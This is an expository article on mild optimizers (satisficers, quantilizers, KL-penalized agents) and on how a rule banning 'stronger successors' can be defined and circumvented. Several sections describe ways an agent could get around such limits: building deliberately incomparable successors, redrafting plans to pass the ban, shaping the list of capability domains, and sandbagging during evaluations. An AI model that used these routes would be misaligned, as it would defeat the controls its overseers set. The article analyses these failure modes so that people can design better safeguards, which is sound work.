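# Defining a "stronger successor" when AI capability has many dimensions

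## Mild optimizers and the successors they might build

An AI system that can write and run software can, in principle, produce other AI systems. It may train a new model, edit its own code, or start an existing program with new instructions. Here, a successor is any system that an agent builds, trains, modifies or starts, including an altered version of itself. Successors are a long-standing concern in AI safety because a safeguard that engineers put into one system does not automatically carry over to the systems it produces.

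The concern is most pressing for mild optimizers, which are agents designed to do well at their goal without searching for the very best plan, in the hope that moderate effort will have moderate side effects. If such an agent can build a system that does search for the very best plan, and can hand the job over to it, its own moderation offers no protection. One remedy is to forbid the agent to build anything stronger than itself. Whether that would work depends on why a mild agent might build a stronger one and on what "stronger" means.

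### Maximizers and satisficers

Decision theorists describe an agent's goal with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. A plan can usually lead to several outcomes, so its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome under the plan. If utility is the number of paperclips, a plan with a 90 per cent chance of ten paperclips and a 10 per cent chance of none has an expected utility of 9. A maximizer is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

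Designers seldom manage to write everything they care about into the utility function. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists cases from simulations. A program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximized its score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never completed the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain that the score and the real aim may be correlated across ordinary plans but not at the extremes, and strong optimization leads to the extremes.

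The oldest answer to this problem is a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 9 paperclips, it would accept the plan above and stop searching, whereas a maximizer would go on to turn whatever it could reach into paperclips.

### The case that a satisficer may build a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why this answer may fail. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer with the same utility function sometimes makes a different one. A world that contains the maximizer therefore has expected utility at least as high as one that contains the satisficer. So if some strategy reaches the satisficer's threshold, becoming a maximizer and letting it carry out the strategy reaches the threshold too. When the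 strategy is complicated and the self-modification is simple, becoming a maximizer is also easier.

Delegation also scores well for another reason. An agent with limited search ability may be unable to find the best plan itself, but it can still benefit from that plan by following a much shorter one, which is to build something that searches better and give it the goal. The expected utility of this short plan is roughly that of whatever the successor finds, minus the utility lost in building the successor. Any harm the successor does along the way lowers the expected utility only if the utility function includes that harm.

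Readers of the post disputed how much the argument proves. A satisficer that can already meet its threshold has no need to change, and one reader asked why it would not simply stay as it was. Another, BruceyB, answered with a game show. A contestant wants an expected 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a round in which the host offers her 9 and, if she declines, 10. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so before the toss her expectation is half of 8 plus half of 9, or 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, and her expectation would be exactly 9. Rewriting herself meets the target and staying as she is does not. (An agent that commits to a whole strategy in advance could decline the 9 without rewriting anything, but it would then be acting just as a maximizer does.)

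A different objection, about the definition, was that one can build the threshold into the utility function, so that every result above 9 paperclips counts as 9. Such an agent gains nothing from a successor that makes more. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximizer of a capped function. The original post warns that a capped maximizer may obsessively recount its paperclips.

The word "want" in the post's title is thus too strong for the general case. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Mild optimization* has a more careful formulation. A satisficer is reflectively consistent, because it will approve building another satisficer, but it is not reflectively stable, because it may approve building a maximizer just as readily. This indifference is enough to cause concern, because the threshold gives no protection whenever the agent happens to choose the maximizer.

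A mathematical result on a related kind of agent supports a similar conclusion. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) considers an agent whose behavior, judged at the outset, falls short of the best possible by at most a small amount ε. The agent discounts future utility by a factor of γ per step. If it can modify itself, the expected loss at step t, compared with acting on its original policy, can grow to the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1−γ). Take γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The most any agent can lose is then 10, so the initial shortfall is 1 per cent of the maximum, but from step 45 onward the bound allows the maximum loss. The paper also shows that the bound is close to tight. The theorem is about agents that become worse at their goal, not agents that become maximizers, but it shows that a small tolerance at the outset does little to constrain the agent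 that acts later.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a mild optimizer with a firmer guarantee. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution: the probabilities with which a trusted source, such as a human, would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks at random from what remains. Write P(a) for the base probability of plan a and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Then

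Q(a) = P(a)/q if a lies in the top fraction q, and Q(a) = 0 otherwise.

Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The "top fraction" is a share of base probability, not of the number of plans. The cut-off is the lowest score for which all higher-scoring plans together have a base probability of at most q, following the formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). A plan that straddles the cut-off receives the remaining probability. At q = 1 the quantilizer reproduces its base distribution. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the plans that the trusted source might conceivably choose.

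The guarantee holds because no plan a receives a probability above P(a)/q. Plans above the cut-off receive exactly that, the plan at the cut-off receives no more, and the rest receive nothing. Summing over any set of plans S, such as all the disastrous ones, shows that Q(S) is at most P(S)/q, so no set becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Likewise, if each plan is assigned any non-negative amount of harm, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows how harmful each plan is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the factor as 10 for a quantilizer that draws on the top 10 per cent and 100 for one that draws on the top 1 per cent. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing achieves more expected utility within the same limit. If no plan may exceed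 P(a)/q, the best one can do is to give the highest-scoring plans as much probability as that limit allows.

To illustrate the bound, suppose that a company asks an agent to shorten its delivery times. The base distribution describes what the company's managers would do, and the managers have four options.

| Plan | Expected utility | Base probability | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
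|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a maximizer and give it the job | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Redesign all the routes | 60 | 0.049 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Hire more drivers | 40 | 0.150 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 20 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |

A maximizer would always choose the first plan. A satisficer with a threshold of 50 would accept either of the first two, and its definition doesn't specify which it would choose. The managers average about 25 and have a one in a thousand chance of building a maximizer. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 doubles the average to about 50 but raises the chance to one in a hundred. At q = 0.01, the average is 64 and the chance is one in ten. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer always builds the maximizer.

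Experiments with quantilizers have had mixed results. Carey trained quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game) and gave them a flawed score to pursue. In all three, they did better on the designers' true measure than programs that maximized the flawed score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the humans at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Carey also found that the theoretical guarantee assumes that the flawed score errs mainly by rating plans too highly. If the score can also underrate plans without limit, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

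### What the bound means for successors

MIRI considered Armstrong's objection and sided with Taylor, arguing that building a maximizer may be an excellent way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will avoid it even when it would yield the highest expected utility.

This answer is broadly right, but "avoid" overstates it. The theorem guarantees only that if the trusted source would build a dangerous successor with probability p, the quantilizer does so with probability at most p/q. Because delegation scores so well, the actual probability may equal that limit, as it does in the table. The risk therefore depends heavily on the base distribution. For managers of a delivery company, p may be tiny, but it may not be for engineers who train and deploy AI systems as part of their ordinary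 work, since building a capable successor would hardly be bizarre for them.

The theorem also concerns a single choice. It covers harm that a successor does later if that harm is counted against the plan that created it, but it does not make the successor a quantilizer. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has "no special reason" to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Repetition also weakens the bound, and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings in which Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. If an agent writes a successor's program in twenty separate steps and quantilizes each step with q = 1/2, each step at most doubles the probability of any given choice. But the whole sequence may become 2^20, or about a million, times as likely, so a program that had a one-in-a-million chance could become likely.

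### A limit on capability

One could try to close this route with a ban on building maximizers. Armstrong thought that only "exceedingly well programmed criteria" would work, since the agent might use any variant of the same trick. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a complex program maximizes anything. A ban would also miss other dangers. One reader of the post pointed out that a satisficer might build a self-copying paperclip machine that is far from a maximizer but still extremely dangerous.

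A limit on the successor's capability looks more promising, because it does not require anyone to classify how the successor makes decisions. It also weakens the incentive to delegate. Demski and Garrabrant observe that successors and tools need to be more capable than the original agent to be worth building, so an agent that may build only systems no stronger than itself has much less to gain from handing over its work. If it does build a maximizer, that maximizer should be able to do little that the agent could not already do. However, the limit also blocks harmless improvements, including those an agent may need to do its job at all.

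All of this assumes that we can tell which of two systems is stronger. This is easy for systems with a single ability, such as chess programs, where the one with the higher rating is stronger. General-purpose systems have many abilities, which a capability profile records as a score for each domain. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. Two systems are incomparable if each is better than the other in some domain.

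Suppose there are only two domains, programming and persuasion, and the builder scores 60 in both. A successor that scores 80 in programming and 70 in persuasion dominates the builder and is clearly stronger. One that scores 50 and 40 is clearly weaker. A third scores 95 in programming and 55 in persuasion, so it is far better than the builder in one domain and slightly worse in the other, which makes the two incomparable. The most literal version of the rule is a dominance ban, under which an agent may not build a successor that dominates it. This ban excludes the first successor and permits the other two. It permits the third only because that successor scores five points lower than the builder in persuasion.

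## What the rule permits when two systems cannot be ranked

The successor that scores 95 in programming and 55 in persuasion passes the dominance ban, which forbids building anything stronger than oneself. It would fail a similar instruction to build only what is no better than oneself, which permits only equal or weaker successors, because it is neither stronger than, equal to, nor weaker than its builder. The two instructions have the same effect for chess programs with ratings, since a program whose rating is not higher than its builder's must have an equal or lower one.

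Capability profiles form a partial order, meaning that some pairs cannot be ranked. The dominance ban and the ceiling rule give different results for those pairs. The ceiling rule permits a successor only if it is no better than its builder in any domain, so it forbids a successor that cannot be ranked against its builder. The dominance ban permits that successor because it does not outrank its builder.

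Both rules forbid a successor that dominates its builder, and both permit one that equals its builder or that the builder dominates. They differ only on incomparable successors, which the dominance ban permits and the ceiling rule forbids. The choice between them therefore matters more if such successors are common.

### How common incomparable systems are

A simple model gives a first estimate of how often two systems cannot be ranked. Suppose we draw a builder and a candidate successor at random from the same population, abilities in different domains are independent, and ties never occur. The candidate then has an even chance of being better in each domain. With d domains, the chance that it is better in all of them is 2^−d, and the chance that it is worse in all of them is the same. The chance that the two are incomparable is therefore 1 − 2^(1−d).

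| Domains | Candidate dominates builder | Incomparable, independent abilities | Incomparable, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 99.9998% | 90% |

On a single scale, the dominance ban and the ceiling rule forbid the same candidates. With ten independent domains, the dominance ban forbids about one candidate in a thousand, while the ceiling rule forbids all but about one in a thousand.

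The 2^−d figure is an average over builders. If a builder is better than 90 per cent of the population in each of ten domains, a random candidate has only a one in ten billion chance of dominating it, so the dominance ban rules out almost no random candidates for such a strong builder. The builder dominates about 35 per cent of candidates, and the remaining 65 per cent are incomparable with it.

Independence is also an extreme assumption. If abilities tend to rise and fall together, as benchmark results for AI models suggest, fewer pairs are incomparable. The last column of the table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that every two domains have a correlation of 0.5. The chance of dominance is then exactly 1/(d+1), because the candidate's lead in each domain behaves like a separate random draw minus one draw common to all the domains, and the candidate leads everywhere only if the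 common draw is the lowest of the d+1. At a correlation of 0.9, the incomparable share for ten domains drops to just under 40 per cent. This is still a large share, and it assumes that nobody designed the candidates with the rule in mind. An agent that chooses its successor's design can make the successor incomparable on purpose, however strongly abilities are correlated in general.

### Four test successors

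Four cases show how each definition of "stronger" applies. In all of them, the builder is a general-purpose AI system that can plan, write programs and converse, but occasionally makes mistakes in long multiplication.

Suppose the builder writes the program for a pocket calculator, which multiplies without error and can do nothing else. The ceiling rule forbids the calculator because it beats its builder at arithmetic. The rule also forbids most useful tools, since people rarely make a tool that is no better than they are at anything. One could try to exempt tools, but the boundary is hard to draw. Arbital points out that even a thermostat does a small amount of optimization, because it forces part of its environment towards a particular temperature, and that there are many intermediate cases between a thermostat and a complete agent.

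**A narrow planner** is far above its builder at one planning task and useless at everything else. It is harmless if the task is timetabling trains, but may be very dangerous if the task is finding ways into guarded computer networks. Its inability to hold a conversation gives little protection, because the builder can talk to people for it. The dominance ban permits both versions, while the ceiling rule forbids both.

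**The generalist** is much better than its builder at everything except one trivial skill, such as reciting the alphabet backwards. It is a stronger successor in any ordinary sense, but the dominance ban permits it because the two systems are incomparable.

Suppose the builder starts an unaltered copy of itself on hardware that runs it 100 times faster, so it does a year's work in less than four days. Whether this copy counts as stronger depends on how one measures the domains. If the tests have no time limit, the copy gets exactly the same scores as its builder, and both rules permit it. If the tests have tight time limits, or if speed counts as a domain of its own, the copy dominates its builder and both rules forbid it.

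| Successor | Relation to builder | Dominance ban | Ceiling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Incomparable | Permits | Forbids |
| Narrow planner | Incomparable | Permits | Forbids |
| Generalist | Incomparable | Permits | Forbids |
| Fast copy, untimed tests | Equal | Permits | Permits |
| Fast copy, timed tests | Dominates | Forbids | Forbids |

A rule's gap is the set of successors it permits even though they carry the danger it was meant to prevent. The dominance ban's gap includes the generalist and the dangerous kind of narrow planner. The ceiling rule bans both, but it also bans the calculator and nearly every other tool, and it still permits the fast copy when the tests are untimed.

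### How often a quantilizer picks a gap plan

A gap does harm only if the agent uses it. For a quantilizer, we can bound how often that happens. As before, P(a) is the probability of plan a under the base distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. Let A be the set of plans the rule allows, and let G be the set of plans in A that build a successor from the gap.

Suppose that the designers first delete the forbidden plans and then quantilize over the rest. Deleting them means that the remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so each allowed plan now has a base probability of P(a)/P(A), where P(A) is the total for all allowed plans. Quantilizing then multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/q. Adding up over the gap plans gives

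Q(G) ≤ P(G) / (q × P(A)).

Suppose the quantilizer chooses among 1,000 equally likely plans with q = 0.05. Without any rule, it picks at random from the best 50. Delegating to a capable successor scores well, so suppose also that the best 25 plans are all dangerous. Ten build a successor that dominates the agent, and 15 build an incomparable one, such as the generalist. The other 975 plans are safe.

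| Situation | Allowed plans | Best 5 per cent | Dangerous plans among them | Chance of a dangerous successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Dominance ban | 990 | 49.5 | 15 | 30% |
| Dominance ban after redrafting | 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The ban removes ten dangerous plans and leaves 15, which lowers the danger from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent. The bound gives the same figure, 0.015/(0.05 × 0.99), because all the gap plans score high enough for the quantilizer to give them as much probability as it can.

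The last row shows what happens if someone redrafts the ten forbidden plans to comply with the rule. Each redraft removes one trivial skill from the successor, which makes it a generalist. Losing that skill barely affects how well the successor does its job, so the plan stays near the top of the list and the danger returns to 50 per cent.

Whether anyone would redraft the plans to comply with the ban depends on whose behavior the base distribution describes. Engineers who have never heard of the ban would have no reason to handicap a system, although some of their designs would be incomparable with the agent by accident. Engineers who work under the ban would soon learn to design around it, and a quantilizer that draws on their habits would sample those designs as ordinary practice. A plan can also be a general instruction, such as "build the most useful system that the rules allow", which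 complies from the start and leads to the generalist without redrafting.

The chance of a dangerous plan also depends on when the agent applies the ban. Suppose the agent quantilizes over all 1,000 plans and checks the rule only afterwards, drawing again from the same 50 whenever it draws a forbidden plan. It then chooses among 40 plans, 15 of them dangerous, so the chance of a dangerous plan is 37.5 per cent. If it instead does nothing after drawing a forbidden plan, the chance is 30 per cent, but one time in five the agent does not act.

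The ceiling rule would remove all 25 dangerous plans from the same list of 1,000. However, P(A) is in the denominator of the bound, so a rule that forbids many plans can make the remaining ones more likely to be chosen. In a different list of 1,000 equally likely plans, 900 might involve writing some tool that beats the agent at something, and the ceiling rule would forbid them all. One of the remaining 100 starts the fast copy, passes because the tests are untimed, and has the highest score of all. Its chance of being chosen rises from 2 per cent without the rule, when it is one of the best 50 plans, to 20 per cent under the rule, when it is one of the best five. The designers can prevent this by raising q to 0.5, so that the agent still chooses among 50 plans, but the agent then draws from half of the permitted plans and does its job less well.

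The bound is useful only with an estimate of P(G). In the first example, keeping the danger below 1 per cent under the ban would require P(G) to be below about 0.0005, or one plan in 2,000. Records of past behavior are weak evidence for such a claim. If 1,000 independent past decisions include no dangerous successor, the standard 95 per cent upper limit on the probability is about 3 in 1,000, which at q = 0.05 limits the danger only to 6 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would require about 6,000 such decisions. By comparison, Carey trained the pinball quantilizer on 380 recorded games. Carey also notes that such a system has access only to samples from the base distribution, which adds a source of error that the theorem leaves out.

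### Satisficers have no such bound

The definition of a satisficer does not limit how probable a particular acceptable plan may be. *Agents that don't become maximisers*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that a plan with higher expected utility is at least as acceptable to a satisficer as one with lower expected utility. The maximizer's choice is therefore always among the satisficer's options.

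The same reasoning applies among the plans that a rule allows. If any of them reaches the threshold, the best one does too, and under the dominance ban the best one may well be the plan that builds the generalist.

If the threshold in the example with 1,000 plans is the score of the fiftieth-best plan, the satisficer accepts any of the best 50, and the chance that it picks a dangerous one could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with or without the ban. A reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* noted that the result depends on the order in which the agent considers its options. This is not reassuring, because delegation is often a short, easy plan that a search may reach early. Arbital compares this to an intelligent person who builds an AI to do their work because that takes less effort.

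A designer could instead have the satisficer choose at random among acceptable plans, weighted by the base distribution. This would turn it into a quantilizer whose q is the combined base probability of the acceptable plans. The bound would then hold, but nobody would have fixed q in advance. If the threshold is so high that only a few unusual plans reach it, q is tiny and the bound is too loose to be useful.

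### Agents with a penalty for straying from the base

Another kind of mild optimizer is much closer to how companies train language models. It maximizes its utility minus a penalty for behaving differently from a base distribution. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(a) is the probability with which the agent chooses plan a, the divergence of π from the base is

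KL(π‖P) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/P(a)),

in units called nats. It is zero if the agent copies the base exactly and infinite if the agent sometimes chooses a plan to which the base gives no probability at all.

The agent picks π to make the expected value of U as large as possible after subtracting β × KL(π‖P), where β sets the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the result. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero, with a multiplier λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* obtains

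U(a) − β(ln(π(a)/P(a)) + 1) + λ = 0,

and solving for π(a) shows that it is proportional to P(a) × exp(U(a)/β).

Like the quantilizer, this agent never chooses a plan that the base rules out, but it has no fixed limit on how far it can raise the probability of other plans, since the factor grows exponentially with utility. In the delivery company example, the managers would build a maximizer with a probability of one in a thousand. That plan had a utility of 100, and the alternatives had 60, 40 and 20. With β = 20, the KL-penalized agent builds the maximizer about 3 per cent of the time. If a better maximizer raised the plan's utility to 200, the agent would build it 84 per cent of the time. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 builds the maximizer 1 per cent of the time in both cases, because it uses utility only to rank the plans.

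This matters for the gap because the agent most raises the probability of the most capable successors. A handicap that makes the maximizer comply with the dominance ban barely changes this. If the handicap lowers the plan's utility by one point, the plan's odds against each alternative fall by only 5 per cent.

Some designs use a fixed KL budget instead of a penalty. This is also a loose constraint, because the budget limits an average over all plans and not each plan separately. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 has a divergence of at most ln 20, or about 3 nats, and can raise the probability of a plan from one in 10,000 to at most 0.2 per cent. An agent limited only by a 3-nat budget can raise the same plan's probability to almost 40 per cent.

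### When the base distribution is a learned predictor

So far the base distribution has been the trusted source's actual behavior, but in practice engineers have only a model that predicts it. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL limit relative to such a model can fail even if the trusted source would never take the dangerous action.

The underlying problem is that closeness does not carry over from one pair of distributions to another. Suppose that engineers would never build a certain successor, but the model that predicts them assigns it a probability of one in a thousand as a precaution. The model still predicts the engineers very well. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the engineers is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do.

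The main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. It concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that gives every computable hypothesis about the trusted source's behavior an initial weight of 2^−n, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program for that hypothesis.

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the trusted source's past behavior. There is a second hypothesis that agrees with it until some new event happens and from then on pursues near-maximal utility.
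2. The program for the second hypothesis is longer by the number of bits it takes to describe the event, the utility function and a few other things. Call this number Δ. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
3. As long as the event has not happened, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favor one over the other.
4. When the event does happen, the predictor still gives a share of at least about 2^−Δ to near-maximal pursuit of utility. An agent can switch to that behavior at a total KL cost of roughly Δ bits, and it pays this cost only once.

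The event might be the agent's first day with access to a new data center. More training data helps only by using up the simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem doesn't specify how large Δ would be for a real system, and real language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors. The paper's experiment therefore tests whether, in practice, simple behavior that no human would show requires only a small KL divergence from the base model. The base model was Mixtral, an openly available language model from 2023, which continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers trained an agent to write the teacher's lines and rewarded it according to how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies.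 They gave the agent a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which the base model also gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction with moderate success. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior with a probability of about one in 22,000 certain, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time. Longer conversations left less divergence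 per token, but the share of empty lines stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent.

The experiment supports the claim that a predictor allows simple behavior that its human sources would not show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the further claim that near-maximal plans are simple. That claim is plausible for successors, because "build the strongest system that the rule permits" is a short description of a plan that may take very long to spell out in detail.

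Quantilizers have the same problem because they also need a base distribution, but a quantilizer with a large q can exploit it less. Suppose that Δ is 20 bits and the predictor gives the dangerous behavior a probability of one in a million. A KL budget of 14 nats would be enough to make the behavior certain, while a quantilizer that chooses a whole plan once, with q = 0.05, raises its probability to one in 50,000.

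### Proposed remedies

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted source and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If even one plausible hypothesis assigns zero probability to the engineers building a certain successor, the predictor does too. The predictor's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, an agent that stays within a KL budget of this predictor also stays within the same budget of the trusted source. The drawbacks are that nobody knows how to compute the predictor efficiently, that the agent sometimes asks for help instead of acting, and that it may be unable to go far beyond what people do.

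The last drawback drew the main objection on LessWrong. One commenter on a post about the paper, also called *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, wrote that the plan works only until people need an AI to do something they could not do themselves. The commenter argued that people can judge results even when they could not have chosen the steps. For example, they can reward a cure for malaria even if finding it took actions that no human would have thought of. Another reply was that rewards are not obviously easier to extend to new situations than normal behavior is. The objection has some force for successors, because a system that cautiously predicts what engineers would do would also block an unfamiliar but harmless tool.

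A commenter on *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspected that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans. If so, a plan to build a generalist could read like ordinary engineering line by line. One reader in the discussion of the paper suggested checking summaries of the agent's output as well as the tokens, but noted that a penalty relative to the true trusted source would already do this.

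One can also make the estimate of utility itself cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model, which is a program that scores a language model's answers, to give low scores when an answer's quality is uncertain. Removing the KL penalty made the results much worse with an ordinary reward model but improved them with the pessimistic one, even though the language model moved far from its base. This suggests that pessimism can help with flaws in the score, but it would protect against a dangerous successor only if the score counted harm the successor might do later.

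*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead describes an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but starts out believing that a reward of −L, a very large loss, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it comes to expect more of them in familiar situations, but it cannot rule out the loss in a new kind of situation. Whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never bring about an event that has a short description unless the mentor has done so first.

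If "starting to train a new AI system" is such an event and no mentor ever does it, the agent will not either. The protection weakens as precedents accumulate, so it would be of limited use where mentors build AI systems as part of their work. A designer could try to single out dangerous successors with a more precise description, but each extra bit in the description doubles the L that the proof requires, and a larger L makes the agent defer to its mentors more often. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that the agent might create a successor without the safeguard. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

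## Comparing builder and successor domain by domain

The dominance ban and the ceiling rule both compare capability profiles, and the example of the fast copy showed how much a profile depends on the choice of domains. Counting every task an agent might conceivably face would avoid that choice, but a theorem from 2015 shows that both rules would then be of little use.

### Counting every possible task

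In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider an agent that, at each step, takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's policy determines its next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. Its environment determines the probability of each observation and reward. The reward at step t has weight γ_t, and the weights have a finite sum, so rewards in the distant future count for little. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected weighted total reward from the first step, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

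If every environment counts as a domain, a policy's capability profile is the list of its values in all of them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal if the list includes all computable environments, which are roughly those a program could simulate.

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. Suppose that a successor does dominate its builder.

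1. The successor then has a higher value in at least one environment, so the two cannot always behave alike. Take the shortest history after which they choose different actions and the choice affects their value. Call the step at which they part k.
2. Now construct a new environment that replays this history up to step k − 1, whatever the agent does.
3. At step k, the environment responds to the agent's action. If the action is the one the builder would choose, the reward is 1 from then on. After any other action, the reward is 0 forever.
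4. Both agents collect the same rewards before step k. From step k onward, the builder receives every possible reward and the successor receives none. The builder is therefore better in this environment, and the successor does not dominate it after all.

Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" because it defends a policy against a rival. The builder's lead in this environment equals the share of the total weight that falls on step k and later. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and the two agents diverge at step 3, the lead is 0.9², or 0.81.

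The builder in the four test cases occasionally makes mistakes in long multiplication. Suppose a successor differs only in getting those products right. In the buddy environment, the rewarded answer is the builder's first wrong product, so the successor gets no reward.

A dominance ban over all computable environments therefore forbids nothing. However much better a successor is at everything people care about, some environment rewards one of its builder's habits. The ceiling rule is too strict. It permits only successors that the builder dominates or equals, and since the theorem rules out dominance, that leaves only exact copies and systems whose differences never affect any reward.

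Limiting the list to simple environments does not help much. Leike and Hutter point out that the buddy environment needs only a finite number of internal states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments.

A tolerance for small differences does not help either. Suppose differences of at most ε don't count under the ban. To dominate, the successor can be at most ε worse in the buddy environment, so the share of weight from step k onward must be at most ε. But the two agents behave identically before step k, and another result in the paper implies that their values in any environment then differ by at most that share. The successor is therefore at most ε better in any environment, which is too small a difference to count under the ban.

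Buddy environments are contrived, and nobody would list "multiplies wrongly in the same way as the builder" as an ability. That is a good reason to leave them out, but then somebody has to decide which tasks matter. One could instead keep every environment and give the contrived ones little weight in an overall score, but Leike and Hutter also show that such a score depends heavily on the weights.

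### Choosing a finite list

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) indicates which capabilities regulators consider important. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security gives an explicitly incomplete list of 14 capabilities that may create large-scale risks, including attacking computer systems, helping to acquire weapons, manipulating people, planning far ahead, evading human oversight and automating AI research.

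If the list of capabilities is incomplete, both rules can miss a stronger successor. One that equals its builder in all 14 listed capabilities and is far better at an unlisted fifteenth passes both the dominance ban and the ceiling rule. Adding the fifteenth to the list would make both rules forbid it. But a longer list also gives a successor more ways to fall short of its builder, and falling short in a single capability is enough to escape the dominance ban, though not the ceiling rule. Lengthening the list therefore usually loosens the ban, but it can only tighten the ceiling rule.

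Dividing a domain has a similar effect. Suppose persuasion is the average of writing and speaking, and the builder scores 60 in everything. Two successors both score 70 in writing and 50 in speaking, but one is better at programming than the builder and the other is worse.

| Successor | Domains on the list | Successor's scores | Dominance ban | Ceiling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better programmer | Programming, persuasion | 80, 60 | Forbids | Forbids |
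| Better programmer | Programming, writing, speaking | 80, 70, 50 | Permits | Forbids |
| Worse programmer | Programming, persuasion | 50, 60 | Permits | Permits |
| Worse programmer | Programming, writing, speaking | 50, 70, 50 | Permits | Forbids |

Neither successor changes between its two rows. When a merged domain's score is an average of its parts' scores, splitting the domain can never make the ban stricter, because a successor that is at least as good as its builder in every part is also at least as good on average. For the same reason, splitting can never make the ceiling rule more lenient. Leike and Hutter's theorem describes the extreme case, in which each environment is its own domain.

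An agent that could influence the list of domains would thus have an incentive to divide them finely under the ban and coarsely under the ceiling rule. Whoever writes the rule should settle the list before the agent starts designing anything and keep the agent from influencing it afterwards.

Even with a fixed list, the agent can influence the scores. It may build a successor that, like the generalist, really lacks some skill, or one that hides a skill during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. The ceiling rule is harder to get past by sandbagging than the ban is, because the successor has to hide every advantage.

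The Code of Practice requires companies to test models with methods that minimize the risk that a model sandbags or that testers fail to bring out what it can do. Testers may give the model more computing time, better tools, different instructions or additional training. Additional training can also show how easily someone could restore a skill that the builder actually removed. If an hour of training restores the generalist's ability to recite the alphabet backwards, the loss of that ability is little reason to treat the generalist as a weaker system.

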